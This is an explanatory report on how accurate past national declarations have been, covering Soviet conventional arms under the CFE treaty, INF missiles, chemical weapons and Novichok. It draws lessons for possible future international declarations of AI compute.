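# How accurate national declarations have been, and what that implies for declaring AI compute

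## What a national declaration is and how it can be wrong

A national declaration is a statement in which a government tells other states, or an international body, what it holds, produces or emits. Governments have declared tanks, missiles, nerve agent, plutonium and greenhouse gases, and some of those declarations later proved false. Researchers now propose that states also declare computing power for artificial intelligence ("AI compute"). If states do so, how much should other states believe them?

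A national declaration of AI compute would probably list a country's AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run AI models, or the data centers that house them, and give their number, type and location. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, includes the number of AI chips in use, their energy use and their location among the things outsiders might check.

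As of December 2026, no international agreement appears to require an inventory of this kind. The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have agreed on much less. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two countries set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The White House's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,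 Bessent says* (2026). Neither report mentions counting chips.

The UN board noted that the EU, the US and China had adopted laws or initiatives under which AI developers report on their own systems. But these companies report to their own regulators, so rival governments learn nothing from the reports. National inventories of AI compute exist only in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and describes a regime in which most existing chips would come under control through declarations that states make when they join.

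### Chips, data centers and EFLOPS

An AI chip does many multiplications and additions at once. Training an AI model consists mostly of this arithmetic, repeated on a huge scale to adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model. Analysts often measure other chips against the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. They convert a mix of chips into a number of "H100-equivalents", in which a chip with half the H100's computing speed counts as half.

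A data center supplies chips with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a site drawing 10 megawatts as holding about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They also cite Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Outsiders therefore know who owns most of the world's AI chips but not where most of them are.

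Governments that publish a national total may give computing speed instead of a chip count. China's official unit is the EFLOPS, which is a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second. The total number of operations also depends on how long the machines run. One EFLOPS of hardware running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, though real workloads fall well short of that. A treaty could limit either speed or total operations, and the abbreviations are easy to confuse because FLOP refers to total operations and FLOPS or FLOP/s to speed.

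A speed figure also means little unless the reader knows how precise the arithmetic is. FP64 stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits, while FP32 keeps about seven and FP16 about three. Many scientific simulations need FP64 because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI models tolerate much lower precision, and developers train most large ones at 16 bits or fewer because the chips then run far faster.

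| Precision | Typical use | Speed of one H100 (operations per second) | H100s needed for one EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | Scientific simulation | about 34 trillion | about 29,000 |
| FP32 | General computing, older AI training | about 67 trillion | about 15,000 |
| FP16 | AI training | about 990 trillion | about 1,000 |

So a government that announces one EFLOPS without naming the precision could have a thousand H100s or nearly thirty thousand.

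### Declarations and published statistics

The most developed system of declarations covers nuclear material. Baker (2023) describes how it works in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. States that have renounced nuclear weapons must declare the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then visit the declared facilities, measure the material and compare it with the accounts. Others may challenge a declaration, and a state that breaks its legal duty to declare is in formal non-compliance.

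Statistical offices publish figures for gross domestic product (GDP) and coal consumption because ministries, lenders and investors want them. Foreign inspectors ordinarily have no right to inspect the factories that the figures cover, and publishing a wrong figure does not breach a treaty. Some reports fall between these statistics and treaty declarations. For example, under guidelines that the IAEA received in 1997, a group of states undertook, as a matter of policy, to publish annual statements of their civil plutonium holdings.

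Both kinds of figure are relevant to compute. Today's national compute totals, including China's, are statistics, and a compute inventory might well begin as voluntary publication before any treaty required it. Both are also produced in much the same way. A national office adds up reports from companies, provinces or military units, each of which may have reasons to distort its own. We can learn from arms declarations what inspectors can catch, and from economic and emissions figures how governments report without inspectors. Economists and atmospheric scientists have independently estimated many of the quantities in those economic and emissions figures.

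### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a government declares the locations and contents of ten arms depots. The declaration is correct if each depot is at its declared location and holds its declared contents. If the government has an eleventh depot that it did not declare, the declaration is incomplete, even if everything in it is true.

Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the depots on the list. If one of the ten entries is false, visiting five depots at random gives them a 50% chance of reaching it, and visiting all ten guarantees it. But to find an eleventh depot that the country did not declare, they need evidence from outside the list, such as a satellite photograph, a defector's account, or factory records showing that the country built more tanks than the ten depots hold.

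The IAEA's older system concentrated on declared facilities, and Baker found that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After such failures came to light, the agency started a program in 1993 to verify "not only the correctness but also the completeness" of what a state declares (IAEA 2022). This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system. That is encouraging, but it is based on a handful of known attempts at cheating, and the record would not include a violation that nobody discovered.

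Even with these powers, the IAEA takes a long time to establish that a declaration is complete. In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 it could conclude this only of the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. In a later statement to the agency's board, the EU (2026) put the numbers at 75 and 63. An unfinished evaluation does not imply that a state is hiding anything, but after a quarter of a century the agency could not confirm completeness in nearly half of the states where it has the most access.

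*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for AI, separating checking declared uses of compute from showing that no one has undeclared uses or hidden data centers.

### Five ways to be wrong

A false count misstates what is at a listed site. The IAEA describes how a state might do this on paper, by overstating the shipments or waste leaving a facility or understating what arrives. An operator can also do it physically, by putting dummy fuel assemblies where the real ones stood or borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are in the building. With chips, a state could record working processors as scrapped. Borrowing would also be easy, since servers can be moved by truck.

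An omission leaves an item or a site off the list. The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and related activities at three locations, which had belonged to a structured program that ran until the early 2000s. Because the omission came to light years later, the agency still could not determine where the material had gone or whether it was outside the agency's control.

In reclassification, a state keeps the items but moves them to a category or place that the rules do not count. The rules often allow this. A state under IAEA safeguards may withdraw nuclear material for a permitted military use such as submarine reactors, provided it first makes an arrangement with the agency, and it may ask for exemptions for limited quantities. A state that uses these provisions as intended deceives no one, but the total under safeguards falls while the material remains. A compute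 agreement that covered only civilian data centers would similarly let a state move chips to military ones. The UN board warned that developers can also rent data center capacity in other jurisdictions. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese customers' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. An inventory organized by territory would list those chips under the host country.

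A convenient definition can make a declared figure low or high without anything being moved. American and Russian treaties limited "deployed" nuclear weapons, which Baker explains meant weapons ready to launch, so warheads in storage did not count. The two sides had agreed on this openly, and anyone who took the treaty number for the size of the whole arsenal misread it. Whoever defines compute for a declaration has a lot of discretion. The choice of numerical precision alone can change a total thirtyfold. The drafter must also decide which processors are AI chips (Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and general-purpose processors out of their analysis) and whether to count chips that are in storage or on order. It matters a great deal whether the definition comes before or after the count.

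Finally, a government may make an honest mistake or lack the information it needs. Epoch AI found no known owner for somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips. A government can compel companies to answer, which Epoch AI cannot, but smugglers will not report their chips. Honest errors can also make deliberate false declarations harder to detect. At nuclear plants that handle powders and liquids, the measured amount of material never exactly matches the records, and operators record the difference as "material unaccounted for". The IAEA lists hiding a diversion within that difference among the known methods of concealment. The difference should be smaller for chips because they come in whole units.

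Accusers can also be wrong. An outside estimate may rest on a bad count or on a different definition from the declaring state's, and the mismatch will make the declaration look like a lie.

### Which way the figures lean

Governments usually have a reason to want the number they report to be higher or lower. For growth figures the pressure tends to be upward, since a higher number helps a provincial official whose promotion depends on growth and a finance ministry that wants to borrow cheaply. In arms control the pressure is usually downward, since a state may have to destroy every tank it declares, or at least show it to foreign inspectors. The pressure on emissions figures is also downward once a country has a target to meet.

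These are tendencies, and they reverse when the number is used for a different purpose. A weak state may exaggerate its arsenal to frighten a neighbor. A high emissions figure is an advantage before a baseline year is fixed, because later cuts then look larger. Knowing what the reader will do with a figure therefore helps in predicting which way it might be wrong. It also helps in judging errors, because a mistake that hurts the reporting government's interests is more likely to be an honest one.

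A declaration of AI compute could be wrong in either direction. With no limits in force, a government would have little reason to understate its total, because a large one signals strength to investors and rivals. Under a treaty that capped compute, the same government would want to declare the smallest total it could defend. Export controls could also discourage a full declaration. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under license, so a Chinese inventory that listed better ones would raise questions about how China got them.

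Secrecy can make a declaration inaccurate even when the state has no wish to break the rules. The UN board observed that basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information, so a defense ministry might want a site left off the list to protect that information. Baker thinks states could accept such disclosure because they have accepted it for more dangerous things. Nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

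## The Soviet declaration of conventional arms in 1990

In November 1990 the Soviet Union declared more than 70,000 tanks, guns, armored vehicles, aircraft and helicopters in Europe, at just under a thousand sites. Few past declarations are as similar to a chip inventory, because the items were numerous, easy to move and often stored under a roof. The United States at first suspected that the Soviet Union had left out as many as 40,000 more items.

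Over the following year it emerged that the Soviet army had lawfully moved tens of thousands of weapons out of Europe before the counting date. It had assigned several thousand others to forces that it claimed the treaty did not cover. It had also left some weapons off the list, but a year later American officials still could not say how many.

### What the treaty counted

The Soviets made the declaration under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). The 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. For decades the Soviet Union had kept far more tanks and artillery in Europe than NATO had, and the treaty was meant to end that advantage.

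The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited five categories of weapon: battle tanks, armored combat vehicles (such as troop carriers), artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), the report on which the US Senate based its vote, the definitions were quite exact. For example, a battle tank weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and had a gun of at least 75 millimeters, and artillery had a caliber of at least 100 millimeters. The limits applied only between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains, so a Soviet tank counted in Moscow but not in Siberia.

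Each state had to reduce its arms to a national ceiling, so its own declaration largely determined how much it had to destroy. The Soviet ceiling for tanks was 13,150. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) lists a corrected Soviet holding of 20,725 tanks, which left 7,575 to destroy or convert.

The declaration also determined how many inspections a state had to accept. In *Inspections and Verification*, another part of its report, the Senate committee explains that each state counted its regiments, air wings, depots and similar units that held treaty weapons. Other states could carry out inspections equal to 20% of that number in the first 120 days and 10% in each of the next three years. NATO had wanted quotas based on territory and quantities of weapons, which would have made the Soviet quota particularly large, but it accepted a Soviet proposal to count units instead.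 States could also request challenge inspections of undeclared sites. These were capped at a percentage of the same quota, and the host could refuse one if it gave reasonable assurances that the site held no treaty weapons.

### The figures handed over in Vienna

From 1973 the two alliances negotiated over cutting troops in Central Europe. They gave up in February 1989, partly because they had never agreed on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had there. The CFE negotiators concentrated on weapons, which are easier to count than soldiers.

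The Warsaw Pact kept its figures secret until January 1989, when it published its first comprehensive list and claimed rough equality with NATO. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*, an American official objected that the Pact had reached this result by including naval forces and US units with missions outside Europe. The official acknowledged that the list showed an Eastern lead in tanks and artillery, only a little smaller than the lead NATO had reported. So the two sides' figures were fairly close on the weapons that mattered most, and they disagreed mainly about what to include.

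On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, delegates exchanged data books in Vienna's Hofburg Palace. The Soviet books listed 20,694 tanks, 29,348 armored vehicles, 13,828 artillery pieces, 6,445 combat aircraft and 1,330 attack helicopters. The tank, armored vehicle and artillery counts could be compared with earlier Soviet figures.

| | July 1988 | August 1990 | November 1990 | Fall since July 1988 | Ceiling |
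|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 | 20,886 (50%) | 13,150 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 | 28,572 (67%) | 13,175 |
| Armored vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 | 28,452 (49%) | 20,000 |
| Total | 141,780 | 75,518 | 63,870 | 77,910 (55%) | 46,325 |

The differences and totals here come from recalculating the Soviet figures. One published version of the table gives 27,452 as the fall in armored vehicles, which is 1,000 too low, and its total for August 1990 is 3,000 too high.

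The number of declared Soviet ground weapons in the zone fell by more than half in 28 months, and by nearly 12,000 in the last three and a half months. Some of the fall may reflect changes in definition, because the two sides did not agree on what counted as a tank until June 1990. The artillery figure looks especially convenient because it was only 653 above the Soviet ceiling.

### Weapons moved east of the Urals

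Soviet diplomats said that most of the missing weapons had left the zone. They said the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and had sent another 8,000 to Asian divisions or to depots beyond the Urals. In all, the Soviets acknowledged moving about 57,300 treaty weapons east.

The Soviet transfers were legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty when they took place (Lowenthal 1992, *The CFE Treaty*, Congressional Research Service). The United States had also moved tanks out of the zone, sending 700 to Egypt, selling 200 to Saudi Arabia and the Gulf states, and shipping about 616 to its own forces in the Gulf. It promised to count the weapons it had sent to the Gulf for its own operation.

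The Soviets had also disclosed much of the movement, though late. In early October 1990 General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, described many of the transfers at a Pentagon press conference. On 13 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, sent US Secretary of State James Baker a letter with figures. The Americans therefore had the main numbers weeks before delegates in Vienna reacted to them with alarm.

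Even so, the effect on the treaty was very large. The Soviets had to destroy about 18,000 ground weapons to reach their ceilings, compared with about 95,000 if they had declared their July 1988 holdings. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recalled that officials had predicted cuts of some 100,000 items. It put the final requirement at about 23,000, which includes aircraft and some weapons that the Soviets later conceded.

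The committee gave three reasons for the transfers: Moscow's unilateral cuts, its agreements to withdraw from Eastern Europe, and the Soviet defense establishment's wish to avoid destroying the weapons. The first two would have emptied many bases even without the third. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had promised in December 1988 to cut 10,000 tanks and 8,500 artillery systems in the zone. But tanks withdrawn from Germany did not have to go past the Urals, so the wish to avoid destroying weapons probably explains much of where they went. The committee declined to assign blame and said the only practical alternative would have been to finish the negotiations faster. An agreement that counted chips on the day of signature would give governments a similar reason to move them in the months before.

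The transfers also reduced the number of places that foreigners could inspect. In early October the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, had informally told other diplomats to expect 1,600 inspectable units when the treaty was signed and about 1,500 after the cuts. The data books listed fewer than 1,000. Soviet diplomats explained that many specialized support units had given up all their treaty weapons and so were no longer subject to inspection.

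The lower count of units reduced the number of inspections available to check it. With 1,500 units the Soviets would have had to accept 300 inspections in the first 120 days, but with fewer than 1,000 they had to accept fewer than 200. The maximum number of challenge inspections in that period, set at 15% of the quota, would have fallen from 45 to under 30. The transfers were lawful, but the list of units was apparently also incomplete. Lowenthal records that President George H. W. Bush, in a report of 24 December 1991, called the Soviet failure to declare all inspectable units a violation.

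### Divisions reassigned to the navy

The Soviets kept other weapons inside the zone but argued that they did not count. The High Command had transferred three motor rifle divisions (mechanized infantry) to the naval infantry, the Soviet marines. It had created a new naval branch, the coastal defense forces, and equipped it with more than 2,600 weapons. It had also assigned armored personnel carriers to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's land-based nuclear missiles.

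| New owner | Tanks | Armored vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Coastal defense | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Total | 933 | 3,426 | 1,080 |

These 5,439 weapons, plus 18 light armored vehicles from civil defense units, account for nearly all of the dispute. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments* puts the original number of uncounted items at over 6,000. In February 1991, within the treaty's 90-day correction period, the Soviets accepted that the weapons of a paramilitary training organization and the tanks and artillery of internal security forces did count, which left almost 5,500 items in dispute.

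The Soviet argument had some basis. The mandate for the talks excluded naval forces, and Moscow concluded that everything belonging to the navy was exempt, including tanks on land. The Soviets also classed the rocket forces' vehicles as internal security equipment, which the treaty did exempt in some cases. However, the treaty counted every weapon of the five kinds unless it fell under a listed exception, and the list did not mention the navy's ground weapons. All 21 other signatories, including the Soviet Union's former allies, rejected the Soviet reading.

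Negotiators had foreseen this maneuver for aircraft. According to *Inspections and Verification*, they had agreed on a separate limit of 400 land-based naval aircraft per country to stop the Soviet Union from shifting planes from its air force to its navy. They had not written an equivalent rule for tanks. They had also agreed that naval infantry would face only challenge inspections, so reassigning a division there made it harder to inspect, even if its weapons still counted toward the treaty limits.

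In the terms used earlier, this was reclassification. The Soviets reported the divisions' reassignment in their own data books, but they claimed an exemption that no other party had accepted and announced it one day before the signing. In December 1990 the Soviet defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, told the American negotiator James Woolsey in Moscow that the equipment might belong in some future naval treaty. Woolsey replied that the United States would accept this "over my dead body". When the corrected Soviet data of 14 February 1991 kept the exemptions, Baker announced that Bush would not submit the treaty to the Senate. In March, Baker told the new Soviet foreign minister, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules."

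### The alleged undercount

US officials also suspected that the Soviets had left out weapons still in the zone. Soon after the exchange, the officials told Bush that the Soviet data fell short by 20,000 to 40,000 items. They listed as missing 6,000 to 11,000 tanks, 12,000 armored vehicles, 12,000 artillery pieces and 3,000 combat aircraft.

The estimate shrank, but accounts conflict about how far. According to one official American history, intelligence agencies had cut it to 2,000 or 3,000 items by January 1991, and the issue could then no longer affect ratification. Yet senators were still pressing the CIA about it in July. *Moscow's CFE data proves to be false* (Gertz, 1991), a newspaper report of 18 July kept in the CIA's archive, said that US officials had lowered their figure from 40,000 to 17,000.

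Gertz was reporting on testimony that Richard Kerr, the CIA's deputy chief, had given the day before. Kerr said that some weapons on their way east had reached their destinations about a month after the signing. Another CIA official put the number at 800 to 1,000. The agency could not tell whether this broke the treaty, because the Soviets had to declare only weapons that were still west of the Urals on 19 November, and it did not know where these had started from. Kerr also said that the Soviets had claimed to have eliminated some items that were still in the zone. He said the discrepancy might be deliberate deception or poor accounting.

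On 25 July Woolsey told the Senate committee that the Soviets had originally failed to declare about 1,000 aircraft and, after complaints, had added between 100 and 200. The figure for combat aircraft rose by 166 in the corrected data, which fits his account. That left about 800 aircraft undeclared, and he had "reasonably good confidence" that another 800 to 1,000 ground weapons were missing from the declaration. He also cited some evidence of a further number, "in the very low thousands", that the Soviets had neither destroyed nor moved out in time.

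| Date | Who gave the figure | Items missing from the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | US officials briefing Bush | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| January 1991 | US intelligence, according to an official history | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| July 1991 | US officials, according to Gertz | 17,000 |
| July 1991 | Woolsey | about 1,600 to 1,800, plus some in the low thousands |
| November 1991 | An additional view printed with the Senate report | 18,000, about 4,000 of them on hard evidence |

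The last entry may explain why the figures conflict. An unsigned additional view, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its report but did not adopt, separated weapons that intelligence had definitely located in the zone from those that analysts inferred were there. The January figure may cover only the first group, and Gertz's figure both. No document shows this, however, and the official history presents its lower number as the whole discrepancy.

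According to the additional view, the analysts used two methods. They estimated what was at the 900 or more declared units in Europe, where sheds hid most of the equipment, and they counted weapons at the depots east of the Urals, where most stood in the open. The second method is a simple form of production accounting. If fewer tanks had arrived in the east than the Soviets said they had sent, the rest might still be in Europe, though the count could not show which unit held them.

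The Soviets raised their declared total by 1,000 items in February 1991, from 71,645 to 72,645, though part of that increase came from giving up claimed exemptions. An omission of 4,000 would be between 5% and 6% of the corrected total, and 18,000 would be about 25%. In his December 1991 report, Bush formally called the underreporting a violation. There is therefore good evidence that some weapons in the zone were missing from the list, but the figure of 18,000 is much less certain. The chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in November 1991 that the amount was still uncertain after a year.

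The original American accusation was badly wrong too. Even if 18,000 is right, US intelligence had overstated the omission by roughly 17,000 to 22,000 items, and if the January figure is right, it had been wrong about nearly all of the alleged omission. The intelligence leaders attributed much of the ambiguity to the scale of the Soviet withdrawals, which American analysts had struggled to follow. Lowenthal noted that when Germany unified and Western officials gained access to East German military records, they also found mistakes in estimates that the West had relied on for years.

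The additional view called the declaration fraud and proposed adding the 18,000 items to the Soviet obligation, nearly doubling it from 19,670 to 37,670. It cited earlier Soviet missile declarations that had turned out to be false, and a Polish colonel who had reportedly given the CIA documents on deliberate undercounting in the troop talks. Fraud is plausible, since the Soviets could move undeclared weapons east instead of destroying them. But an army that was shipping tens of thousands of weapons across a continent could also have lost track of a few thousand, and the public evidence does not settle which happened.

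### The settlement of June 1991

The Soviets gave way on the naval weapons in late May 1991, when Gorbachev sent Moiseyev to Washington with new proposals. The signatories met in Vienna on 14 June. The British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the result would make the Soviet Union comply in practice with the treaty's limits (Hansard, 1991).

"In practice" was an important qualification, because the Soviets never accepted the other states' reading of the treaty. They made a separate, legally binding statement that the naval infantry and coastal defense forces could keep their weapons, but that the Soviet Union would cut an equal number elsewhere: 933 tanks, 1,725 armored vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The Soviet Union also accepted challenge inspections of those forces. The rocket forces' 1,701 vehicles stayed outside the treaty limits, under a separate cap. According to the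 *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, the most important clause may have been the general rule that, from then on, every weapon on land in the zone of a type the treaty limited would count toward the limits, whichever service held it, unless the texts specifically exempted it.

Some of the promised cuts were themselves reclassifications. The Soviets could remove 753 of the armored vehicles from the count by replacing the seats on one side with welded ammunition racks. Each converted vehicle could carry fewer soldiers and became a "look-alike" that the treaty did not limit. Half of the other cuts had to take place inside the zone, including 467 of the 933 tanks.

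The Soviets also made a pledge, politically but not legally binding, to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armored vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. These 14,500 items were about a quarter of the weapons they had moved east. They promised "sufficient visible evidence" of the destruction, meaning evidence that other states' satellites could see, but foreign inspectors would have no right to visit.

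Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July, and the Senate approved it on 25 November by 90 votes to 4. The senators attached a condition that the government keep seeking clarification of the Soviet figures, and seek further cuts if the president found that any state had held more than it declared. The executive branch calculated the Soviet obligation from the Soviet data, although American intelligence considered those data wrong.

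Russia inherited the pledge when the Soviet Union broke up, but it was slow to destroy the weapons. In January 1995 the US arms control agency told Congress of its "serious concern" about the pace and about how anyone could validate the cuts. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general said that Russia could not afford to finish on time, and that the weapons were no threat because weather and neglect had ruined them.

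In May 1996 the signatories accepted a new deadline of 2000. Russia agreed to display the weathered tanks and armored vehicles with their hatches and engine covers open, and to provide documents on the destruction. It also agreed to invite foreign experts, at their own expense, to examine the vehicles before they were scrapped. This gave the other signatories a limited form of on-site checking, five years after they had settled for satellites alone.

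## Soviet declarations of missiles, chemical weapons and germ weapons

While the Soviet Union was arguing with 21 other states about its tanks, it was also making declarations about missiles, chemical weapons and germ weapons. Foreign inspectors could check some of these much more thoroughly than others. They visited every declared missile site within three months of the missile treaty taking effect. They watched Russia destroy its declared chemical stockpile, but no treaty ever gave them the right to enter a germ laboratory.

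The missile figures were largely accurate, apart from 72 missiles in Eastern Europe. The declared total of chemical weapons was probably about right, but Russia did not declare a new family of nerve agents. The germ weapon declarations were false for years.

### How inspectors tested the missile data

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, which obliged them to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. They exchanged data current as of 1 November 1987 and updated them the following June. The data included coordinates, a diagram and the number of missiles and launchers for each site, and dimensions, weight and a photograph for each type of missile. The Soviet list of June 1988 had 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers at 130 sites. The American list had 846 missiles at 31 sites.

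According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, American inspection teams named the site they wanted to see only after landing at Moscow or Ulan-Ude. The Soviets then had one hour to stop moving missiles and launchers out of the site and nine hours to get the team there. Up to ten inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item.

In July and August 1988 the Americans conducted 114 such inspections covering 129 sites. They set up a permanent post at the gate of the remaining site, the Votkinsk missile factory. They also watched the Soviets destroy the missiles, and for 13 years they could make up to 185 short-notice visits in total to listed sites.

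Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* reviews the six Soviet violations that the US executive branch reported to Congress in March 1993. The Soviets made errors in their data, which they corrected in the summer of 1988. They left two SS-12 missiles at a base after the removal deadline, and briefly parked some SS-20s outside the boundaries of two elimination sites. For ten days in 1990 they refused to let the Americans X-ray missiles leaving Votkinsk. The other two violations concerned how they transported missiles and gave notice of movements.

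Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control treaties for the majority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thought none of this was militarily significant and attributed most of it to sloppiness. He supported the treaty, but the executive branch also concluded that the Soviet Union had eliminated everything it had declared.

The Soviets declared 200 SS-23s, a mobile missile with a range of about 500 kilometers, when they signed the treaty and 239 when it took effect (Hyde 1990). Some of the increase may have been new production, which the treaty did not yet ban. Henry Hyde, then the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, noted in *The SS-23 Issue* that American analysts could not have disputed either figure. In its publication for 1988, the Pentagon had said only that there were more than 75.

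### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

In October 1989 the Soviets announced that they had finished destroying their SS-23s. The following March a spokesman for East Germany's defense ministry told a newspaper that the country's army still had 24 of them and four launchers (Wentker, *The German Democratic Republic, Gorbachev, and the INF Treaty*). Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have 24 each. The 72 missiles equaled 30% of the SS-23s the Soviets had declared, but only 4% of all the missiles on their list.

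The Soviet government replied that it had handed the missiles over before signing the treaty, to countries that were not parties to it. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) dates the transfers to two years before the signing. The US government examined the matter in its February 1991 noncompliance report and in a supplement that September. It found that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith, because its understandings with the three allies amounted to "an undisclosed program of cooperation". It also found that the Soviets had probably violated the treaty by failing to destroy, by the agreed procedures, the re-entry vehicles (the front sections that carry the warheads) associated with these missiles.

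The American negotiators had never asked about such programs. Hafemeister explains that this was partly because Washington did not want to discuss West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles, which were under joint control with the United States. But the Pershings were publicly known, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl publicly promised in August 1987 to give them up. The Soviet foreign minister had called them "the obstacle No. 1" to a treaty while Moscow's allies secretly had the same number of SS-23s. The charge of bad faith therefore seems fair, though the legal case against the transfers was weak.

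Inspectors could not have found these missiles, because they had no right to visit sites not on the list. Hyde thought the Americans would have been "totally in the dark" without the political changes in Eastern Europe, but he may have been too pessimistic. According to the Roanoke Times' *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990), an American military mission driving through East Germany had photographed what looked like a battalion of SS-23s with East German markings. If it took the photographs before the East German announcement, Washington already had some evidence of its own.

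The United States then spent years persuading the new owners to scrap the missiles. Germany and the Czech Republic had done so by 1997, but Bulgaria and Slovakia still had fewer than ten each and cited cost, the environment and national security as reasons for keeping them. The last ones were scrapped in 2002. A government about to join a compute agreement could similarly transfer chips to an ally, so negotiators would need to ask about recent transfers as well as current holdings.

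### The chemical stockpile

The Soviet government did not admit to having chemical weapons until 1987. That December its foreign ministry announced that its stocks "do not exceed 50,000 tons in terms of poisoning substance", meaning the weight of the agent without the shells and bombs. The statement, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile*, dismissed Western claims of 250,000 to 700,000 tons as deception.

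Western governments did not believe the new figure. A British defense minister had told Parliament the year before that the Soviets had about 300,000 tonnes of nerve agent alone (Hansard 1986). His successor complained that the Soviets had offered no supporting data. In November 1990 the British still estimated the stockpile at several times 50,000 tonnes (Hansard 1990).

Russia later joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, and declared a stockpile of 39,967 tonnes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the treaty. Russia destroyed this stockpile at seven plants under OPCW verification, and the last plant finished in September 2017 (OPCW, 2017). The declared total is consistent with the 1987 announcement, which gave only an upper limit. The Soviets were wrong to say that the American stockpile was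 about the same size as theirs. SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone* (2017) puts it at roughly 30,000 tonnes.

Western estimates of the Soviet chemical stockpile were most likely far too high, although the Soviets may have dumped or destroyed older agent before 1987. If the British estimate of 1986 had been right, Russia would have left more than 250,000 tonnes of nerve agent out of its declaration. Nobody has found such a stock. It would have needed many depots and a large staff to guard leaking munitions, and some of those people would probably have talked after 1991.

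Western governments published little about how they reached their figures. The British government said its figures were based on "sensitive information" (Hansard, 1988). Different definitions could explain part of the gap, because a filled shell weighs several times as much as the agent inside it, but the British minister had specified nerve agent. The CIA's declassified paper *Soviet Chemical Warfare Agent Production Program* suggests another explanation. American analysts believed that the Soviets were making only a few hundred tons a year but could have made far more, largely undetected. A stockpile estimate based on production capacity would have been too high if the factories were not running at full rate.

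A high figure was also useful in Washington, where Congress had approved new American chemical weapons on the grounds that the Soviets had built up massive stocks.

Verifying the destruction did not establish whether the declaration was complete, and in 2010 the US government was still "unable to ascertain" this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*.

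### Novichok

The strongest doubts concern which agents Russia declared. From the 1970s, Soviet chemists secretly developed a new family of nerve agents called Novichok. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the program, described it in the Moscow press in the early 1990s. Russian authorities arrested him for revealing state secrets and dropped the case in 1994.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare any toxic chemical they hold as a weapon, whether or not it is on the convention's lists. They must also declare facilities they have used mainly to develop such weapons since 1946.

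In March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and had no record of any state declaring a Novichok agent. In 2020 a similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denied responsibility for both attacks and denied having a Novichok program.

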